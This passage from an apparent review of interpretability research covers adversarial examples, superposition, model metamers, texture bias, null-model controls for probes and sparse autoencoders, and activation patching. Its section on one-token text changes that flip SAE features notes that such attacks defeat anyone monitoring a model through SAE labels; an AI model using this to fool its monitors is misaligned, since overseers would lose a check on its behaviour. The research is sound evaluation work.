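Some of the accuracy with random targets comes from patterns that people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that altering an image towards "dog" may also slightly strengthen its robust dog features. Because random labels are otherwise unrelated to the visible content, a new network can learn from this slight correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on the images with random targets, using ten features that provably withstand small changes, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images. The same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance, when the training images had rule-based targets. His objection therefore weakens the 63.3% result for random targets but not the 43.7% result for rule-based targets.

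In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) raised a more general doubt. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. He thought the wrong labels leak information about the first network, and that the altered images do the same. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the leaked information is the features the first network uses, which is their own hypothesis. Wallace's labels also carry information about the first network because that network chose them. In the original experiment, the labels were chosen at random or by a fixed rule, so the useful information had to be in the altered pixels.

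The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes that if adversarial examples came only from the quirks of a hastily fitted program, they should not carry over from one network to another, yet they often do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that rarely do. He altered each image so that one network chose the target class while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still chose the correct class. With a limit on how much any pixel could change, ordinary attacks fooled a freshly trained network into choosing the target 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for his attacks. Both kinds fooled the original network more than 98% of the time.

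Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with the next class as each image's target. A network trained on his altered images classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the alterations. When the training images came from ordinary attacks of the same size, the network classified 23.7% correctly and assigned 40.4% to the next class, so the visible content still had more influence than the fragile patterns. The order reversed when he limited the Euclidean length of the change instead, with 33.2% classified correctly and 27.3% assigned to the next class.

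Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise when the data contain no fragile patterns. He trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. The network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image, although a simple classifier for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel.

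In reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that some do, so fixing the quirks of individual networks will not remove the problem. That seems right, and the remaining dispute is about what proportion of adversarial examples come from useful features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to measure the proportions. They pass the original image and the altered one through four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, and compute

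score = (distance between the average outputs for the two images) / (typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes).

A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the image had changed class, so the attack altered a feature of the data. A score near 0 means that the attack used a quirk of one network, called an adversarial bug. A sizeable share of successful weak attacks use such bugs, but above a certain strength, most successful attacks alter fragile features.

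Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, like those used in training, to the attacked images. Images from ordinary attacks were still classified as the target class 95.1% of the time. For images built not to transfer to other networks, this fell to 3.9%, and the network returned to the correct class on 85.7% of them. A bug therefore tends to occupy a narrow region that a slight change to the image is enough to leave. The score assumes that separately trained networks learn the same features of the data. Crawford and colleagues accept that this assumption will fail for some network designs and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

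How useful a fragile feature is also depends on how a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took fragile features obtained by attacking networks trained on labelled images and gave them to networks that learn without labels. The fragile features became largely useless, while robust features stayed about as useful as natural ones. This suggests that many fragile features are shortcuts suited to one kind of training. They can still help classify new photographs, but researchers should be cautious about treating them as undiscovered facts about what the photographs show.

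### Superposition as a cause of fragility

A rival account of adversarial examples starts with how networks represent features. A layer with 500 dimensions can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works because most features are absent from most inputs, so few overlaps cause interference at once.

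Let *a*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i* and *v*ᵢ its direction, with length one. Reading off feature *j* then gives

reading of *j* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ), summed over the other features *i*.

Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with a network's "dog" direction by 0.05, half of them positively and half negatively. Any of these features that are present in an image will change the "dog" reading slightly, and the sum of these changes is called interference. An ordinary image might contain 20 of the features at strength 1. Since their signs vary, they partly cancel, and the interference is typically about √20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.22. An attacker can instead raise every feature with a positive overlap by 0.02 and lower every feature with a negative overlap by 0.02. The reading then rises by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, as if a dog were present, even though no feature has changed by more than 0.02.

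In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis gave four lines of evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition contributes to fragility and may be its main cause. One is the theoretical argument that superposition can account for several known facts, such as the noisy look of adversarial patterns, which would follow if an attack changes many unrelated features at once. They say it also explains the relabelling experiment, because the alterations would contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because these facts were already known and other accounts also explain them.

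Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to squeeze 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how rare the features were in the training data, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features settle into pairs that point in opposite directions. To test the reverse effect, they trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These had less superposition than networks trained only on clean data of the same kind. In the examples they compared, interference was about twice as large in the network trained only on clean data.

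Gorton and Lewis's last line of evidence comes from ResNet18, an image classifier of realistic size. With the same number of active dictionary entries, SAEs reconstructed the network's activations more accurately when it had been adversarially trained, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that the average number of active entries at the network's last stage rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 on images altered by a strong, multi-step attack. Earlier stages showed increases of roughly 10% to 40%, and a weaker, one-step attack had almost no effect at the last stage.

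The evidence from ResNet18 is indirect. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody has a way to change superposition in a full-size network without changing anything else, so they could not test whether superposition causes fragility there. A network trained to resist attacks may keep less detail about each image, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct even if its features overlapped just as much. An SAE may also need more entries for an attacked image simply because the image's activations are unlike those the SAE was trained on.

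*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicts the best attack on a network that reads each class along a direction *w*. An attack from class *j* to class *k* should alter each input in proportion to how much that input's direction inside the network lines up with *w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ. In small linear networks, the attacks found by a standard search had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When each class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

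They also found a reason why attacks transfer between networks. When features in the training data occurred together in a fixed pattern, separately trained networks arranged their directions in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. When the features were uncorrelated, the arrangements differed and 5% transferred.

In larger image classifiers, an attack's predicted side effects on other classes match the actual ones more closely when the network has to pack its classes more tightly. Stevinson and colleagues built vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and forced the classes through a narrow layer. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network also classified images much less accurately (58.7% against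 89.3%). Without any narrow layer, stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 as the network came to use fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

Other measurements complicate the link. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count a layer's effective features as

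*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of total activation that goes to SAE entry *i*. If 1,000 entries are equally active, *F* is 1,000, and if a few dominate, it is much smaller. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. If superposition were what makes networks fragile, adversarial training should always lower it. Bereska and colleagues found that it lowered *F* by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes but raised it to as much as twice the original level on tasks with two. Wide networks also tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many.

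This result rules out the claim that more superposition always means more fragility. It does not refute Gorton and Lewis, because *F* is also a proxy. It depends on the settings of the SAE, and it counts features without measuring how badly they interfere. A network could in principle hold more features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains little.

### What fragility implies for a label

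Suppose an auditor finds that slightly altering a photograph of a truck makes a direction labelled "dog" strongly active. If the direction tracks a fragile but useful pattern, the label is incomplete, because the alteration added a pattern that does occur with dogs in the data. If the cause is superposition, the label may be right, and many small overlaps with other directions have produced a false reading. If the cause is a bug, the alteration corresponds to nothing in the data, and the auditor can learn little from it about what the direction does on ordinary images.

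The auditor can test for bugs fairly easily by showing the altered photograph to other networks, or by shifting it slightly. Separating the other two explanations is harder, because both predict that attacks will transfer and both can account for the relabelling experiment. They also overlap, since a network may store a fragile pattern in superposition with others. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile if it is not. A direct test would change how much the features overlap while keeping the data fixed. Researchers have done this only in small networks and in networks with a deliberately narrow layer.

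Under either of these explanations the label "dog" may support an average-case claim about ordinary photographs, but not a worst-case one.

### Images that a network treats as the same

An adversarial example looks almost the same as the original to people, but a network classifies it differently. Researchers can also look for the reverse, inputs that produce the same activations in a network but that people perceive as different. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural image or sound. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for two colours that look identical although their light differs. If people and the network are insensitive to the same details, people should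 recognise the metamer as the original object or word.

For images, participants chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Metamers from late layers were often unrecognisable to people, even though the network still assigned them to the right category. This happened with both vision and hearing networks, whether or not they were trained with labels. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but people still classified them less accurately than the networks did.

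Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too, and their accuracy was a good predictor of human accuracy. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to be specific to each network, like the bugs that Nakkiran constructed. Networks that resisted attack did not reliably have recognisable metamers, so a network can resemble people on one of these tests but not the other.

Researchers most often look for concepts such as "dog" in late layers. If a metamer is made to match a dog photograph's activations at one of these layers, a probe on that layer must give the same result for both images, however accurate it is on natural images. But nobody would come across such a metamer by chance, so the finding is mainly evidence against worst-case claims.

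### Texture and shape

A network may also pick the right category for reasons that differ from a person's. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 about 22%. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so accuracy on those alone could not have revealed the difference.

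The preference for texture over shape is not a fixed property of neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues retrained the same ResNet-50 on images repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless for classification, and the share of its choices based on shape rose to about 81%. In 2023, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reported 87% for a very large network trained on ordinary images. In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues found lower figures for models that combine vision with language. They moved one such model between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt, so the figure for these systems partly reflects the prompt.

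In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the test itself. They argue that forcing a network to choose between two cues does not separate the cue it prefers from the cues it needs. They removed shape, texture or colour from images one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. On this measure, older networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance. This is compatible with the result of Geirhos and colleagues if a network uses local outlines on ordinary images but follows texture when the two conflict in an artificial image. In that case, "this network recognises objects by texture" is too broad a claim, and "it chooses texture over global shape when they conflict" is closer to what Geirhos and colleagues measured.

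### Adversarial images shown to people

If some adversarial patterns are real regularities, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that images built to fool several networks at once also shifted people's answers when shown for less than a tenth of a second. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues altered a photograph in two ways, for instance towards "cat" and towards "truck", and asked people which version looked more like a cat. Both alterations were the same size, so a dislike of noisy images could not favour either version. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

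These results support the view that some adversarial patterns carry information that human vision also picks up. But they show only that the patterns sway people and networks in the same direction, which is a much weaker similarity than making the same decisions. In Nakkiran's experiments, a standard attack made the target network choose the intended class in more than 99% of cases, whereas participants in the human experiments leaned only slightly towards one of two nearly identical pictures.

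### Whether networks and people share concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts of the world. They propose creating words for machine concepts that have no name, and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey a precise meaning. As a demonstration, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word let users control the length of answers, and another made answers more varied.

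The demonstration shows that a new word can steer a model, but not that models contain concepts people lack, because people already have the concepts of length and variety. Chess provides better evidence of such concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing only against itself, so it had no human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for directions that separate the lines of play it preferred from weaker ones. They kept the directions that another version of the program could learn from and that positions from human games did not capture well.

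The researchers then gave four grandmasters chess puzzles that illustrated these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. Four players are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, and practice may explain part of it. But the result suggests that experts can learn a machine concept even if it has no name and is missing from human play.

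There is also evidence that different networks converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. In one test, they used captioned photographs to check whether pictures that are neighbours in a vision network have captions that are neighbours in a language model. Better language models agreed more with a strong vision network. The agreement was well above chance but reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Barez and colleagues list the idea among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

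Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from different random starting points and found that the networks placed their class directions in similar arrangements. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between arrangements was 0.80 to 0.99, and "cat" lay closer to "dog" than to unrelated classes, as it would if a person arranged them.

Agreement between networks is not enough to show that they agree with people. The fragile features in the relabelling experiment are common to many networks, which is why attacks that exploit them transfer from one network to another, but people barely respond to these features. Networks trained on the same photographs can all learn to detect a collar instead of the dog wearing it. To support a claim about human concepts, a researcher has to compare networks with people directly, on inputs where a human concept and its likely substitutes lead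 to different answers.

By that standard, claims of broad similarity hold up best. Networks and people agree on the category of most ordinary photographs, and the finding that a network places cats nearer to dogs than to trucks has survived changes of random seed. People also share some of the networks' sensitivity to adversarial patterns, but only weakly. Claims that a network uses the same cues as people hold up less well, since the two responded differently to images with conflicting cues, and retraining on repainted images moved the result from 22% to 81%. For most networks tested so far, experiments with metamers contradict the claim that a late layer discards the same details as human vision. AlphaZero's concepts passed a different kind of test, in which the grandmasters applied them to positions they had not studied.

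## Control experiments on the interpretability tools

Claims that a network has or lacks a concept often depend on a tool that detects the concept in the network's activations. Researchers can check such a tool with a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed finding should be absent. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so a tool that finds the same structure in it as in a trained network has not measured learning.

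Suppose a tool finds a "sentiment feature" in 90% of networks that have learned to recognise sentiment and in 85% of networks that have not. Finding the feature multiplies the odds that a network has learned to recognise sentiment by 90/85, or about 1.06, which raises a 50% probability to 51%. If the tool found the feature in only 5% of the networks that had not learned, the odds would rise 18-fold and the probability would rise from 50% to 95%. A researcher who tested only networks that had learned the task could not distinguish these two cases, because the tool finds the feature in 90% of those networks in both.

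A good null model removes the thing the claim is about and keeps everything else. Randomizing the network's weights removes what it learned in training but keeps the input text and the network's design. If the labels are randomized instead, the trained network stays the same but the probe's task becomes meaningless. Because these controls remove different things, a tool can pass one and fail the other.

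### Early controls with random weights and random labels

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. Some kinds of map changed, as they should. Others, such as those from the popular method guided backpropagation, stayed almost the same even when the network could no longer classify anything. These maps mostly traced edges in the photograph, which a simple edge detector can do without access to any network. A bird's outline on such a map would therefore look like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird" even if the network were guessing.

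Probes need a different control, because a probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising which word has which label. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels.

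Suppose a flexible probe predicts the part of speech correctly for 96% of words and gets 91% of random labels right, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The flexible probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe, so memorising could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in real probes.

### A significance test against random networks

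The dead salmon in the brain scanner was a null model too. A dead fish cannot judge emotions, so any sign that it did had to come from the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar example with BERT, a language model from 2018. In this example, BERT had entirely random weights and processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

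The paper turns the comparison into a significance test. A researcher applies the same tool to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Twenty copies are too few if a researcher tests many layers, because each test adds another chance of a false positive, the problem the salmon study originally demonstrated. A researcher who tests twelve layers and corrects for this by dividing the 5% threshold by twelve needs at least 239 random copies.

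The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the probes on random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. For the locations of places, the random copies of Pythia-160m kept the trained word embeddings and had randomised later weights, and probes on the trained model's final layers still did significantly better.

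It would be a mistake to credit the sentiment result to training. A random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, and a word such as "awful" predicts the review's verdict quite well.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of several random versions of each model. One version had the model's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either with or without the trained word embeddings.

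To score an SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 of its dictionary entries. A larger language model wrote a label for each entry from the passages that activated it, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the entry. A high score means the label predicts the entry's behaviour. Scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear gap.

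Another control kept the trained model but replaced each occurrence of a word with a new random vector, so repeated words no longer matched. The scores fell close to chance. A high score therefore seems to depend more on consistent structure in the input than on anything the model learned.

This makes sense mathematically. Suppose the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz* + noise, where *z* lists a few active features and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

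*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise.

The features and their strengths stay the same, and only their directions change. If *z* contains an entry for the word "Monday", an SAE can find a "Monday" feature in the output of a random layer, and the label will be correct. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

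The similar scores therefore don't show that SAEs find only trivial features in trained models, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this. Another measurement did separate the two cases. For each entry, they computed the entropy of its activation across different words,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the entry's total activation that falls on word *i*. An entry that responds only to "Monday" has *H* = 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has *H* = log 8. In trained models, *H* rose with depth, so later features depended less on single words. In random models it stayed low. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since an entry that responds to unrelated words also scores high, and the model fed with noise had high entropy throughout. It is more useful together with the label score than alone.

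### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each dictionary entry is active, and a decoder, which holds the entries' directions. They fixed the encoder at random values in one version and the decoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. Most experiments used the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries.

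The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs on almost every measure. It explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same type, and its label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It matched or exceeded the ordinary SAE in a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an entry can change substantially while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. A unit vector with that cosine can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Each entry could therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

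The fully frozen versions are better null models, and most of their scores were clearly lower. They explained about 60% of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on the editing test, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. With a random encoder, only about 30% of entries had a label score above 0.7. The exception was a test that picks the single entry that best detects a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Guessing would score 0.50 on this test. An SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary one, and one with a random encoder scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will track a broad concept by chance.

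Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features and combined about 20 of them in each example. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about 67% of the variation. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real text, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

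### A failed search for linguistic abstraction

Controls can also test a claim about one kind of knowledge. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, tried to find how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They used two standard methods and concluded that neither could support a claim about how models do this.

Psychologists have collected lists of properties that people associate with words, and one method trains a simple model to predict these lists from the words' embeddings. High accuracy supposedly shows that the embeddings contain knowledge of those properties. On 541 concepts, Abdelhalim and colleagues obtained a score of 0.25 from BERT's embeddings. Predicting the property lists from themselves gave only 0.27, so the method was already near its ceiling.

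They then replaced each word's correct category with a random one, so that a dog might no longer count as an animal, and left the other properties unchanged. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A researcher who took 0.25 as evidence that the embeddings represent categories would have drawn the same conclusion with random categories. The unchanged properties may account for most of the score, so the small drop doesn't show that the embeddings don't represent categories. Scoring the categories separately would be a more direct test.

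Abdelhalim and colleagues also state that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones, but their figures do not support this. Shuffling reduced the score from 0.25 to 0.10 on the same collection and from 0.74 to 0.30 on another. Entirely random values scored 0.01 on both. Some of the original score comes from the pattern of the data, but the real properties are far more predictable than shuffled ones.

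The other method reads relations between words from the model's attention heads. If the position of "Labradoodle" draws heavily on the position of "dog", a researcher may infer that the model has linked the two concepts. This assumes that each position still stands for its original word in later layers. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers the activations at a position resembled the original word's embedding much less. They also found that attention maps still looked linguistically plausible after they shuffled the embeddings or added noise. The paper gives no figures for either result. The lower similarity is ambiguous, since a layer can rotate a word's representation without losing the word. But the attention maps have the same fault as the saliency maps that still looked plausible with random weights.

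### SAE labels under small changes to the text

A tool that passes every test on ordinary inputs can still fail on inputs altered slightly to fool it. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of SAEs on two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, in which a single token was changed in a short text. The texts were harmful and harmless instructions, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art and science.

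The aim in some tests was to change the whole set of active SAE features, and in others to switch one chosen feature on or off. The change could move the features in any direction away from those of the original text, or towards those of an unrelated text.

| Aim of the one-token change | Result |
|---|---|
| Move the active features away from the original set | Only about 20% to 30% of the original features remained |
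| Move them towards those of an unrelated text | The overlap with that text nearly doubled, from a starting point below 30% |
| Switch a chosen feature on or off | Over 60% of the chosen features could change, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off |
| Switch on the least active features | Failed consistently, probably because many of these features never activate on any text |

These are averages over attempts at each position in the text, so an attacker who chose the best position would do better. Li and colleagues also switched off features that had clear, consistent labels in a public database.

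Ordinary rewording had a smaller effect. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the active features stayed the same, and none of the individual features Li and colleagues tracked switched on or off. They had chosen the most and least active features for this test, which are the hardest to switch, so the result is weak evidence about features closer to the threshold.

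Li and colleagues attribute the fragility mainly to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They trained a linear probe on each model's activations to detect one broad property per dataset, such as whether an instruction was harmful. After the attacks, the probes' miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The models' summaries of the altered texts also rarely reflected the inserted token. So the models still represented the main subject of the text even though many SAE features changed.

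An SAE could exaggerate a small change because each feature has a cut-off. If a feature counts as active only above 1.00, a fall from 1.01 to 0.99 makes it inactive. Many features near their cut-offs could switch on or off at once even though the network's activations have barely changed.

The probe results don't establish that the activations hardly moved, because a linear probe measures one direction out of thousands, and the activations could change a great deal at right angles to it without affecting the probe. Li and colleagues suggest that small changes to a text can cause disproportionate changes in a model's activations, and that the model's layers probably explain why the attacks work differently at different depths. Changing one token in a text of 5 to 30 tokens can also change its meaning, as inserting "not" does, and an SAE should respond to such a change.

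To separate these explanations, researchers could measure how far an attack moves the activations, then move them the same distance in random directions and count how many features change. If many features change in both cases, the SAE is unstable even to ordinary noise. If only the attack changes them, the cause is the same kind of directed search that defeats weighted sums. If the attack moves the activations much further than swapping in a synonym does, much of the instability comes from the model. In every case, the attack still succeeds against someone who monitors the model by its SAE labels.

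### Feature visualisations that show unrelated images

A feature visualisation is an image that a computer adjusts until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Researchers then look at the image and guess what the unit detects. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues modified networks so that the visualisations showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to the units' normal role, while the networks behaved almost as before on natural images. This is possible because visualisations look very unlike photographs, so a network can process the two differently.

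That experiment required someone to tamper with the network, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also compared visualisations with natural images in an ordinary classifier. In most layers, the visualisations produced activations quite unlike those of natural images from the same class. A visualisation can therefore mislead even if nobody intended it to. The natural check is to collect photographs that strongly activate the unit and see whether they contain what the visualisation seems to show.

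### Different features from different random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. If an SAE finds the features a model really uses, training with another seed should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same instability in several layers of three language models, and concluded that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the model's own features.

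TopK SAEs were less stable across seeds than an older type of SAE, even with the same number of active features. This is surprising because TopK recovered nearly all the true features in the easier of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests, and SAEs that do so must learn mostly the same features. Real activations probably don't have the tidy structure of that test's data.

A feature that appears with only one seed may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But as a group they reflected small subspaces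 that recurred across seeds, which each SAE had divided up differently. Similarly, two maps can describe the same plain using different axes, one with north and east, the other with north-east and north-west.

A researcher can therefore make a better-supported claim about such a subspace than about any one feature within it. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs mostly missed the rare features. This is a particular concern for auditors, who may be looking for a rare behaviour.

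### A checklist of controls

Many people who use these tools do not check them systematically. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 38.2% had relied on sanity checks in a recent project, and 23.5% either had not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. The survey also found that 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

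Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who use SAEs report how many features never activate, how many are duplicates and how many recur across seeds. They also recommend looking for findings that hold across several types of SAE. The table adds the controls from the experiments above. Passing all of these checks would still not show that the network uses what the tool found. Showing that requires an experiment that changes the activations.

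| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Apply the tool to many copies of the network with random weights | Crediting training with structure that comes from the input or the network's design |
| Train the probe on random labels | Mistaking the probe's own memorising for information in the activations |
| Fix part of the SAE at random values | Crediting learned features with a score that a large random dictionary can reach |
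| Test the tool on artificial data with known features | Taking good reconstruction as proof that the tool found the right parts |
| Corrupt only the property in the claim | Relying on a score that depends on other properties |
| Replace words with synonyms, then search for harmful changes | Trusting labels that change when the meaning does not |
| Compare visualisations with photographs that activate the same unit | Labelling a unit from an image unlike anything it normally receives |
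| Repeat the training with other seeds | Treating one arbitrary way of dividing the activations as the network's own |

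## Experiments that intervene on activations

A probe can read a property from a network's activations even if the network never uses it. Consider a small network that receives a number *x*, sets three internal units to *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. A probe can read *x* perfectly from *h*₁, but the output does not depend on *h*₁. An experimenter can discover this by changing the units one at a time, since the output changes when *h*₃ is changed but not when *h*₁ is.

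Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call methods that only record activations observation-based and methods that change them intervention-based. Interventions give stronger evidence of a cause because the experimenter chooses the new value. In ordinary data, *h*₁ and *h*₃ always change together, so recording alone cannot separate their effects.

The unit *h*₂ is always 0 in ordinary use, but setting it to 1 adds 2 to the output. This experiment correctly shows that *h*₂ can affect the output, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that it does so in ordinary use.

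### Activation patching on the name task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to explain how GPT-2 small picks the next word in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the wrong one.

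To test one attention head, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence, then on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, and saved the head's output from the second run. They then ran the original sentence again, replacing the head's output with the saved one. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head had been carrying information about the names. They used a refinement called path patching, which sends the replaced output only along chosen routes, such as directly to the model's final scores without passing through other heads.

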